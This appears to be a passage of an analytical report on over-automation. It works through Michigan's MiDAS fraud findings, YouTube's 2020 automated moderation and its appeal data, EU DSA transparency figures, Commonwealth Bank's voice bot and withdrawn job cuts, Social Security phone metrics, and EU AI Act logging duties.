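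The comparison still shows that staff involvement alone doesn't make an automated decision safe, since nearly 10,000 wrong findings went through after a referral to an investigator. The phrase "some level of staff involvement" could mean that the employee phoned the claimant, read the file or only approved the result.

A bankruptcy case over a finding from before MiDAS shows how little could be learned about a review from the agency's records. The judge noted that the agency had not identified the examiner and that there was no evidence of whether the examiner had considered the answers given by the claimant, Barrid Green. The judge therefore heard the evidence himself and concluded that Green had in fact hidden his wages.

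### Averaged wages and missing answers

For the 6,872 reversals in the interim batch, the agency published its reasons. The case numbers below follow from its percentages.

| Reason for the reversal | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,948 |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 1,031 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
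| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 344 |
| The appeals system had sent the case back | 0.5% | 34 |

Averaging spreads the wages an employer reports for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $900 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer reports $4,500 for the quarter, which averages $346 a week, so she appears to have concealed $346 in each of the eight weeks, or about $2,770 in total. Both reports are correct. The error comes from assigning part of her earlier wages to weeks when she earned nothing.

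MiDAS spread the earnings of Kevin Grifka, an electrician, over a period when he was out of work. The agency then demanded over $12,000 from him and took $9,000 from his tax refunds. In a May 2015 memo to the US Department of Labor, which Gerdes reprints, Gray and his colleague Luke Shaefer wrote that a person reading Grifka's file would have spotted the mistake. Later figures make that doubtful, because in almost 5,000 cases a finding based on averaged wages had survived some staff involvement.

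Averaging was an agency practice as well as a step in the software, which may explain why employees accepted it. An investigator who followed the practice would have repeated the calculation and confirmed the mismatch. To avoid this, the reviewer needed the actual weekly payroll, or permission to reject a case without it.

The missing review was a separate fault from the wage averaging. In 22.5% of the reversals, about 1,550 cases, the agency reversed its finding because it had reached the claimant or finally considered information that had arrived late. Better wage data would not have fixed these cases. Calling every claimant would not have reliably fixed the averaging either, since a claimant might not have kept the payslips needed to disprove it. Without the 4,948 averaging cases, the agency would still have reversed 1,924 of the remaining 9,506, or about 20%.

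Replaying a case with the employer's weekly payroll would reveal an averaging error. This requires a log that records whether each weekly wage came from the employer or was calculated. Having a trained employee contact the claimant would reveal a failure of review.

The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't, so the 72% may include some claimants who committed fraud that the agency could no longer prove. The figure also covers only cases with staff involvement, and averaging may have been more or less common in fully automatic cases.

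MiDAS's underlying records may also have been faulty. Government Technology reported that agency officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before August 2015. Officials would neither confirm nor deny that something had gone wrong when they imported and converted data from the old mainframe.

### Warning signs before August 2015

The agency had several signals that something was wrong, but each could also pass for good news.

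| Signal | Figures | Favourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud cases | About five times the earlier average soon after launch | Better detection |
| Eligibility decisions on matters other than how a job ended | 30 per 1,000 initial and weekly claims in 2013, 85 in 2014 | Faster processing |
| Appeals | Judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings they considered; the backlog of all appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015 | Claimants brought new facts to the hearing |
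| Penalty fund | About $3 million in 2011; over $69 million roughly a year after launch | Money recovered from fraudsters |

Shaefer and Gray calculated the eligibility figures from federal data. The rise came partly from multiple decisions about the same claim. In one of their examples, a claimant received 20 notices about a single issue, ten for overpayment and ten for fraud. The Auditor General counted 60,324 fraud findings on 47,350 claims, so the number of findings overstated the number of people accused.

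The appeals were the most informative signal, because judges should have upheld more fraud findings if detection had improved. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud appeals, and far less often in fraud appeals. Operators can monitor appeals continuously for this purpose, as YouTube later did.

Only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, were appealed, so the appeals alone could not establish whether the other findings were sound. Michigan is unusual because the agency later reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed, and it reversed 70% of them. The reversal rate among appeals was higher than the overall error rate, but most findings were wrong in both groups.

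The penalty fund's growth is weaker evidence about MiDAS, because it is usually measured from 2011, two years before the system launched. A 2011 law let the agency keep part of what it collected from fraud cases. By 2016 the fund held about $155 million, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

This income helps explain why the agency did not stop the system despite the signals. In the Auditor General's sample, penalties averaged about $4,000 per finding against people who had not answered. If 85% of findings were wrong, a reviewer who corrected one wrong finding in ten would have prevented an average of about $340 in unjustified penalties per case reviewed, enough to pay for several hours of work. The agency never collected much of this money, and it owed refunds in only 13% of the reversals in the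 interim batch. But the money it did collect was a loss to claimants and income to the state, so the agency's accounts did not show that it had automated too much.

A federal district court's opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw) quotes Stephen Geskey, who headed the agency's policy unit, as saying that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell whether he had given it to the director at the time, Sharon Moffet-Massey, or to her predecessor. Clay Tierney, who led the MiDAS project, testified that he and Geskey had looked into a complaint that the agency treated all overpayments as fraud and had found that it did not. A random re-check of even 100 fraud findings would probably have shown that they were wrong.

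In June 2015, after Shaefer and Gray had written to the Department of Labor, Michigan's unemployment agency still insisted that the system was working properly, according to FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015). Moffet-Massey turned off automatic fraud decisions around August, when staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, but in September she still defended the decisions as legal. In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, a spokesman blamed inaccurate information from employers and said there was "nothing wrong with the system". Employers' information contributed to some false findings, but the agency had chosen to treat a mismatch and an unanswered form as proof of fraud.

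### Settlements and refunds

In November 2015, the Department of Labor formally found that the automatic decisions had violated federal rules. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the settlement codified practices the agency had adopted after August 2015. Bridge Michigan reported that the settlement also ended the averaging of wages and required the agency to give people proper notice and a chance to respond before it collected money. These terms addressed both the faulty data and the missing review. Legislators later cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

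The refunds totaled $20.8 million, but the agency again had trouble reaching people. In February 2019, the state asked the public to help find about 500 residents who had not claimed their money (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019).

Claimants had mixed results in court. In June 2023, a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune from four claimants' remaining claims, because no earlier case had clearly established that the notices and appeal procedures were inadequate in the claimants' situation. The court did not decide whether the forms had violated the Constitution. In a separate case, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

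The state has hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS. Kohl notes that federal guidance from 2023 prevents states from making such decisions without human review. She also wrote in 2024 that the agency was still taking wages from some people because they had missed the 30-day deadline, even if they had never received the notice.

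## YouTube's appeals after it cut human moderation in 2020

YouTube expected mistakes from the start when it relied more on automated moderation. After the pandemic sent many of its moderators home in March 2020, the company let software remove more videos without human review and set aside extra resources for appeals. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, kept its fraud software running while judges overturned most of the findings that people appealed. Appeals are useful for tracking errors because they arrive every day, but the YouTube figures are easy to misread.

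### Removing videos without a reviewer

YouTube normally used software to find videos that might break its rules and people to judge most of them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter. Tubefilter (2020) put their number at roughly 10,000 reviewers.

With far fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove only what they had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove videos itself. It chose the second option, knowing that some of these videos would be innocent. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted an even lower level of accuracy. To limit the damage to creators, it issued no strikes for removals without human review unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. (A strike temporarily stops a channel from posting, and three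 within 90 days end the channel.)

Removing human reviewers can increase the number of wrong removals even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos, of which 600 break the rules, and reviewers judge 95% of each kind correctly. They remove 570 of the 600 bad videos and 20 of the 400 acceptable ones, so about 3% of removals are wrong. If the software removes all 1,000 without review, 400 of the removals, or 40%, are wrong.

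### Appeals and reversals in two quarters

MyJoyOnline (2020) gives the exact number of appeals in each quarter, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the number of videos reinstated in the second quarter. The number reinstated in the first quarter comes from applying YouTube's reversal rate of 25% to that quarter's appeals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Growth |
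|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 1.9 times |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | 2.0 times |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 161,000 | 3.9 times |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 49% | 2.0 times |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 | 1.05 times |
| Successful appeals per 1,000 removals | 6.7 | 14.1 | 2.1 times |
| Other appeals per 1,000 removals | 20.5 | 14.4 | 0.7 times |

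Tubefilter reports 6.1 million removals in the first quarter and TheWrap reports 5.6 million. YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled fits the lower figure better. The first-quarter appeal rate was 27 per 1,000 removals using the higher figure and 30 using the lower one, so the rate hardly changed between the first and second quarters in either case. The first quarter was also a low starting point. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports almost 9 million removals in the second quarter of 2019, so removals in the second quarter of 2020 were only 27% higher than a year earlier.

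The doubling of appeals is weak evidence of worse decisions. At the first quarter's appeal rate, the second quarter's 11.4 million removals would have led to about 310,000 appeals, close to the actual number. The reversal rate is better evidence because extra removals of the same quality would not have changed it. If it had stayed at 25%, YouTube would have reinstated about 81,000 videos, half as many as it did.

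### Other explanations for the higher reversal rate

The appeal rate barely rose, so an easier appeals process probably doesn't explain the increase in appeals. Easier appeals would also tend to attract people with weaker cases, which would lower the reversal rate.

The suspension of most strikes is a better rival explanation, but at most a partial one. A creator with a weak case might appeal to remove a strike but not bother if there is no penalty. Unsuccessful appeals per 1,000 removals did fall, which would have raised the reversal rate even if the software and reviewers had been as accurate as before. But a drop in weak appeals can't explain why successful appeals per 1,000 removals doubled.

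The extra resources for appeals may have affected when videos were reinstated. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, creators have 30 days to appeal, and a reinstatement may relate to a removal or appeal from an earlier quarter. Suppose YouTube held all the appeals from the last two weeks of March until April and then granted half of them. Counting those reinstatements in the first quarter instead would change the two quarters' reversal rates to about 32% and 46%, which still leaves a large gap.

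New appeal reviewers may also have been more lenient. Even reviewers with unchanged standards might overrule a machine more readily than a colleague. YouTube could test this by giving reviewers a mix of old and new appeals without telling them when the video was removed or whether a person or a machine made the decision.

A change in the mix of videos could raise the overall reversal rate even if accuracy stayed the same in each category. If, for example, appeals succeeded 60% of the time for child safety and extremism but 10% of the time for everything else, the first group's share of appeals would have to grow from 30% to 80% for the overall rate to rise from 25% to 50%. Its share of removals grew much less, from roughly a quarter or a third (the published growth figures conflict) to 42%. The mix may have contributed, but it probably wasn't the main cause unless the creators of these videos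 also became much more likely to appeal. Reversal rates for each category would show whether it was.

The remaining explanation is that YouTube removed videos on weaker evidence, which it acknowledged doing for child safety and extremism. This explains why decisions got worse, but it is harder to tell how much of the damage came from the lower standard and how much from the missing reviewers. To separate the two, YouTube would have to log the software's score for each video, the threshold in force and whether a person had checked the removal. It could then re-evaluate a sample of the second-quarter cases with the old threshold, with human review, and with both.

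### The removals that nobody appealed

The 49% reversal rate covers only the removals that creators appealed, about 3% of the total, so it does not mean that half of all removals were wrong. The 161,000 reinstatements amount to 1.4% of all removals. If the unappealed removals had been wrong just as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have made about 5.6 million mistakes.

The true number of wrong removals could lie almost anywhere between these figures. Spammers who know their videos break the rules have little reason to appeal, which makes the reversal rate among appeals higher than the error rate among all removals. But many people with innocent videos don't appeal either. MyJoyOnline reports that three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many of their creators may not have thought an appeal worth the trouble. YouTube also said that reviewers normally clear millions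 of flagged videos a quarter, so wrong removals could have far outnumbered reinstatements, though the company didn't necessarily remove every video that the software flagged.

Michigan re-examined every case, but YouTube could have narrowed this range by checking a random sample. A sample of 1,000 removals would have been enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, and a separate sample for each category would have shown where the software most needed supervision.

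Appeals are better at detecting a sudden change. YouTube received about 25,000 appeals a week in the second quarter. With that many decisions, chance would move the weekly reversal rate by only about half a percentage point, so a rise from 25% to 50% would be obvious from one week's decisions. The company should group appeals by the date of removal, because otherwise appeals of older removals will obscure the effect of a new threshold. It should also track successful appeals per 1,000 removals, since the reversal rate can fall just because more people with weak cases appeal.

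Between July and September 2022, YouTube removed more than 5.6 million videos, received roughly 271,000 appeals and reinstated about 29,000 videos (Google, 2022). The reversal rate was 11%, less than half the rate of early 2020. Most of this apparent improvement came from a doubling of unsuccessful appeals. Successful appeals fell by less than a quarter, from 6.7 to 5.2 per 1,000 removals.

The signal also depends on counting appeals and reinstatements correctly. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that in June 2020 the company stopped including appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions, in its total of appeals against removals. In 2024 it found that bugs had inflated the number of reinstatements for one quarter, and corrected the figure from 31,183 to 26,483.

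### Harmful videos left online

Creators appeal when YouTube removes their videos, so the reversal rate doesn't count harmful videos that stay online. YouTube could have lowered the rate by removing only the most obvious violations and leaving up many more harmful videos. Measuring how many it missed requires checking videos that are still available.

YouTube does this with its Violative View Rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explains that reviewers check a sample of viewed videos and estimate the share of all views that went to videos that break the rules, excluding spam. Google's *Transparency Report* gives these 95% intervals:

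| Quarter | Share of views on videos that broke the rules |
|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 0.16–0.18% |
| January–March 2020 | 0.17–0.20% |
| April–June 2020 | 0.18–0.21% |
| July–September 2020 | 0.15–0.17% |

The record number of removals did not visibly reduce the rate. The policy may still have helped, because the rate might have risen sharply if YouTube had left flagged videos online until someone could check them. Removing videos with hardly any views also has little effect on a measure based on views. The figures for the first two quarters are less certain than the intervals suggest, because YouTube had too few reviewers to check the whole sample in late March and early April.

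In September 2020 YouTube brought back more human moderators. The Financial Times, quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020), reported that the videos removed under reduced oversight included "a significant proportion that broke no rules". Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said the company had decided to err on the side of protecting users, even if that meant removing more videos, because machines couldn't be as precise as humans. He also said YouTube needed trained people for nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment.

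Mohan's defence is stronger for some videos than for others. If a flagged video has a 20% chance of breaking the rules, removing it immediately makes sense only if leaving up a bad video does more than four times as much harm as removing an innocent one. That is plausible for a video that endangers a child, but less so for one with a mildly misleading title. YouTube also made wrong removals less harmful by not issuing strikes and by handling appeals quickly. It did not publish error rates by category, so outsiders can't judge where it automated too much. Once reviewers were available again, the case for removing borderline videos without human review was much weaker.

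### Reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires large platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. The reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. This requirement is separate from the EU AI Act's logging rules.

According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), software made the initial detection in about 99% of the YouTube moderation actions from January to June 2025 for which the company recorded a detection method. Moderators may review a video after the software flags it, so this figure doesn't measure the share of decisions made without a person.

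Users in the EU filed 489,532 complaints about YouTube's decisions in those six months. YouTube reversed its decision in 247,357 cases and upheld it in 193,764, a reversal rate of 56% among the complaints it decided. That rate is higher than in 2020, but most of the reversals concerned limits on a video's advertising income, not removals. Google warns that the figures are not directly comparable with its older reports on removals.

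YouTube imposed 264,579 income restrictions in the same period. If more than half of the 247,357 reversals concerned such restrictions, YouTube reversed the equivalent of at least 47% of them after complaints, although some of the reversed restrictions may date from before January. Google encourages creators to complain and calls the reversals "an expected outcome" of a system that protects users, creators and advertisers. But an operator with such figures should consider checking these cases before it restricts the income.

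The DSA also lets people complain when a platform leaves up content that they reported. Only 5,782 of the YouTube complaints, about 1%, were of this kind, so complaints still provide little information about harmful videos that nobody has reported.

Google's report used the Violative View Rate as its accuracy indicator for YouTube. The rate was 0.14% to 0.15% in the second quarter of 2025, but it doesn't count wrongly removed videos. The same report describes a better method for Google Maps, in which people re-checked a random sample of user contributions and found that the automated decisions were right 88% of the time, with a 95% interval of 81% to 92%.

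### How comparable the new figures are

The first reports in a standard EU format appeared in February 2026 and cover July to December 2025. The new rules, quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), require "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Precision is the share of automatic removals that were right, and recall is the share of all rule-breaking content that the software removed. To calculate recall, a platform needs to know how much rule-breaking content its software missed.

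*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight platforms. For videos and other user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92%, a precision of 86.35% and a recall of 0.15%. The precision implies that about 14% of automatic removals were wrong, and it measures mistakes far more directly than the reversal rate does.

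The accuracy figure is nearly meaningless because almost all the content followed the rules. If all three figures describe the same items, about 10,800 of every million broke the rules, and the software removed about 19, 16 of them correctly. Software that removed nothing would also have been right about 98.92% of the time. The very low recall is also hard to reconcile with Google's statement that automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content it acts on. Recall may be so low because it excludes videos that software flagged and a person then removed, but the three numbers alone can't confirm this.

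Comparing platforms is also difficult. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%, while TikTok reported 92% and 94%. These figures don't show which platform moderates better unless both sampled similar content and applied similar rules. YouTube broke its figures down by country, although the reporting rules require a breakdown by language, and Pinterest provided neither.

The standard format makes contradictions easier to find. The EU also keeps a public database in which platforms must file a record of each moderation decision. The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that matching categories would allow consistency checks between the reports and this database. Trujillo and colleagues ran such a check and found that YouTube had reported 29.95 million actions against user content on its own initiative under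 its terms of service, but the database contained only about 170,000. The two totals nearly matched for YouTube's advertisements. Because of the gap for user content, the database is not a complete audit trail of YouTube's decisions.

Across all platforms, users had appealed 165 million decisions under the DSA by February 2026 and won 30% of those appeals, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That figure combines removals, account suspensions and reductions in visibility, so it isn't directly comparable with YouTube's rates of 25% and 49% in 2020.

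Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, so that the platform isn't the only judge of its own mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists YouTube among the platforms it covers, and the Centre accepts disputes about content left up as well as content removed. Few YouTube cases get that far. Google counted 78 eligible complaints to such bodies about YouTube in the first half of 2025. The bodies decided 12 on the merits, all against YouTube, and Google reported that it had implemented none of the rulings. These rulings are a reason for someone outside the company to re-check a random sample of YouTube's millions of removals. They can't establish an error rate themselves, because there are only 12 and users chose which disputes to pursue.

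## Commonwealth Bank's voice bot and the rise in calls

When a phone bot fails them, many customers call again, and they rarely file an appeal the way YouTube creators do over a removed video. Repeat calls, waiting times and staff overtime can therefore show that a call centre has automated too much. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced job cuts after its new voice bot had supposedly reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but it withdrew the cuts within a month.

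The bot went live in June, according to the Finance Sector Union, quoted in iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bot identifies what each caller wants and passes the call to a specialist if necessary. In late July the bank said it would cut 45 customer service roles. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the bank gave the figure of 2,000 calls as its reason for no longer needing the staff. The union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank let the 45 employees choose whether to stay in their roles, move to another job at the bank or leave, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

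### What the bank admitted

The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", that the roles were not redundant and that it had apologised. In that statement, it did not mention call volumes, overtime or the bot's performance. At the bank's annual meeting, its chairman, Paul O'Malley, said "We made a mistake" and gave the same explanation, according to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*.

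The account of rising calls comes from the Finance Sector Union. Its members said managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. Management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

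The Australian Financial Review partly supports this account. According to Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, the newspaper reported that the bank had to concede that calls had risen. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of the same report, describes the concession as about workloads. Calls therefore probably rose, but none of these accounts gives weekly counts.

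The union also disputed the 2,000 figure. In *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the Finance Sector Union complained that the bank had provided no evidence for it, and later wrote in *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do* that the claim did not stand up in the tribunal dispute. The bank's statement conceded a mistake about staffing but did not concede that the bot had failed.

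### Why 2,000 fewer calls did not justify 45 job cuts

Both sides could have been right about the calls. If demand grew by 5,000 calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, employees would have had 2,000 fewer calls than without the bot but 3,000 more than before, so the bank would still have needed its staff.

The claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week was also small. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the bank's contact centre received about 50,000 phone calls a day. If the volume was similar in mid-2025, the reduction was about 0.6% of all calls, and a 1% rise in demand would have more than offset it.

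Handling 2,000 calls a week would not keep 45 people busy either. At 38 hours a week each, 45 full-time employees provide 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes per call. Even if they spent only half their paid time on the phone, each call would have had to last about 26 minutes.

The bank may have expected other savings. If the bot found out each caller's question in advance and so shortened each call by ten seconds, it would save over 900 hours a week at 50,000 calls a day. The bank also had some reason to trust automation, since its call waiting times had fallen by 40% in the year after it added AI messaging to its app, according to Information Age's *CBA replaces 90 support staff with AI chatbot*. But fewer phone calls can't easily explain every job cut, because Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, had spent the previous few years developing scripts and testing responses for a messaging chatbot.

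### What a call centre can measure

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Calls ended without a transfer | Calls that finish with the bot, as a share of all calls it took | Includes people who hung up in frustration |
| Problems solved | Customers who confirm that the problem is solved, or requests completed in the account records | Few customers answer surveys |
| Repeat calls | Customers who ring again about the same matter within, say, seven days | Misses people who try a branch or give up |
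| Transfers | Calls the bot passes to a person, as a share of all calls it took | Falls if the bot makes it harder to reach a person |
| Waiting time | Time from asking for a person to reaching one, including any wait for a callback | Leaves out callers who never reach anyone |
| Overtime | Extra hours worked, plus supervisors' hours on the phones | Also rises with sickness and vacancies |

The share of calls that end without a transfer is easy to calculate because it requires only the bot's log. To count repeat calls, the company also needs an identifier to link each customer's calls and a label for the subject of each call. Overtime is in the payroll records, so the team that runs the bot may never see it.

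Overtime alone doesn't prove that a bot is failing. Commonwealth Bank had about 220 open frontline roles in its retail division when it announced the cuts, so vacancies might explain some of the extra hours. The bot is a more likely cause if overtime and repeat calls both rise soon after its launch, and mostly for the subjects it handles.

### An invented week of 10,000 calls

Suppose 10,000 customers ring a bank in one week, each with one problem. The bot ends 40% of the calls without a transfer, and the bank reports that it has saved its staff 4,000 calls. But a third of those 4,000 customers, about 1,333 people, ring again and reach an employee. Staff therefore take 7,333 calls. The bot has saved them 2,667 calls, or 27% of the original 10,000, so the bank's figure is 50% too high.

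The saving in staff time is smaller still, because bots tend to handle the easiest questions. Suppose each call that the bot ended would have taken an employee three minutes, and every other call, including repeat calls, takes eight.

| | Calls to staff | Staff hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 10,000 | 1,000 | |
| Bot, and nobody rings again | 6,000 | 800 | 20% |
| Bot, and a third ring again | 7,333 | 978 | 2% |

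If the repeat calls took nine minutes each, perhaps because customers had to explain the problem twice, the bot would save no staff time. A manager who cut staff by 40% would have 600 staff hours for 978 hours of work, and the shortfall would cause overtime and longer waits.

The headline figure overstates the saving even more if repeat callers have to go through the bot again. With the same rates on every attempt, total calls rise by 15% to about 11,540, although the number of problems hasn't changed. The bot ends 4,615 of these calls, but the real saving is only 3,077, because the company counts another saved call each time the bot fails the same customer.

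Even the real reduction in calls doesn't measure how many problems the bot solved, because some of the customers who didn't ring again may have given up, gone to a branch or missed a payment.

### Separating the bot from other causes

Calls can rise for reasons unrelated to a bot. Australia's financial year ends on 30 June, so a June launch may coincide with a seasonal increase in questions about tax and statements. A new product, an outage or a wave of fraud could also increase calls. Comparing July with the previous July would remove the effect of a regular seasonal pattern but not that of a one-off event.

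The best test is to send a random tenth of customers straight to staff, as before, while the rest go through the bot. The bank would assign customers rather than calls, so that someone who rings twice stays in the same group. It would follow both groups for a week after their first call and compare the staff minutes used per customer, including chats and branch visits. A new product or the time of year would affect both groups equally.

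The test would also show how many people call again after speaking to an employee. If 30% do, the bot explains little of a 33% repeat rate. With 10,000 customers a week, the smaller group would have about 1,000 people, enough to estimate a repeat rate of 10% to within two percentage points. Waiting times are less useful for this comparison because both groups join the same queue.

If the bank has already launched the bot for everyone, it can compare call volumes for subjects the bot handles, such as account balances, with those for subjects it always passes to staff. A similar rise in both would suggest higher demand. This evidence is weaker because an event such as an interest rate change may affect some subjects more than others.

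### Social Security's waits before and after extra staff

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, published figures from before and after it assigned more staff to answer its phones. It had added a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), automation handled about 2.9 million calls a month in the year to September 2025, up from 300,000 a month the year before. Some of the increase may be a counting error, because the agency counted automated responses instead of calls until April.

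The number of employees available for the phone line fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the line. The "average speed of answer" improved from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 minutes in July. In its own July announcement, reported in Axios' *Social Security Administration announces reduced phone, in-person wait times* (2025), the agency gave the average as 6 minutes.

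The extra staff probably helped, but other changes may have contributed. A new law affecting over 3.2 million people had caused a surge of calls from January to March, which may still have been subsiding. The average also did not simply follow staff numbers. It had been about 13 minutes in October, when the agency had roughly 700 more employees on the line than in June.

The average also didn't show that service was getting worse, because the agency counts a caller who immediately accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. People who stayed on hold waited 51 minutes in October and, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), 64.5 minutes in June. By September their wait had fallen to 19 minutes, which is better evidence of improvement than the headline figure.

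Over the year, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who had waited on hold for an average of 59 minutes, and returned another 23.8 million calls after an average of 1 hour 51 minutes. Counting the wait for a callback as zero gives an average wait of 16.6 minutes, close to the 15.9 minutes that the agency published. Counting the actual callback times gives an average of about 96 minutes. Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than spending an hour on hold, but it still delays help. Neither average includes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without any service.

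The agency also knew little about whether its automation solved problems. In its survey, 87% of respondents said their first contact had resolved the issue, but the survey excluded callers who dealt only with the automated system. The auditors did not examine whether moving staff to the phones had harmed service at the field offices.

### Companies that kept their automation

According to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*, the Swedish payments company had effectively replaced 700 people with a chatbot by 2024, but service quality fell and the company said in May 2025 that it was hiring people again. Klarna kept the chatbot. CXM (2025) reported in November that it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million. These figures cover workload and savings, so they don't show whether rehiring improved the service.

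The cosmetics company L'Oréal has automated some of the steps its advisers take while helping customers. To issue a discount code, an adviser used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes and can now type a request instead, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). If each case takes 64% less time, an adviser could handle almost three times as many. This use of automation is promising because it removes clerical work and leaves an adviser on the case to notice a mistake. Tracking repeat contacts would show whether the faster cases were also solved.

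Commonwealth Bank has also continued to automate. Its newer system, built with Microsoft, answers simple questions, follows a fixed process for issues like fraud disputes, and passes customers who seem vulnerable to a specialist, along with the context of the conversation. According to Tarre, the bank said about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. To check that figure, the bank would need to link its chat and phone logs and count the customers who rang about the same problem within a week.

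## What the EU AI Act and NIST say about logs and monitoring

A bank can link its chat and phone logs only if it recorded the details needed to match them. The EU AI Act will require logs for some AI systems, but it lets the companies that build those systems decide most of what the logs contain. In the United States, NIST published a survey in March 2026 of the problems people have in monitoring deployed AI, but the survey sets no rules.

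### Who must do what, and from when

The Act's logging duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including AI for remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), hiring and deciding who receives public benefits. The rest are products, or safety parts of products, that EU product law already regulates. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work.

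| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
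| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale |

Most of the failures described so far would fall outside these duties even if they had happened in the EU. A coding agent or a bot that routes phone calls is not normally high-risk. Michigan's fraud system, MiDAS, comes closest to being high-risk because it made decisions about public benefits. But the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and MiDAS followed fixed rules, so it might not count as AI.

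The duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

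Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the required logs. Without version records, it would also be hard to prove that the design had changed. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

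The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with later dates for some new prohibitions and parts of Chapter III. Article 72, which requires monitoring after sale, is not among these exceptions, so it is formally in force. The classification of systems as high-risk is not yet in force, however, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

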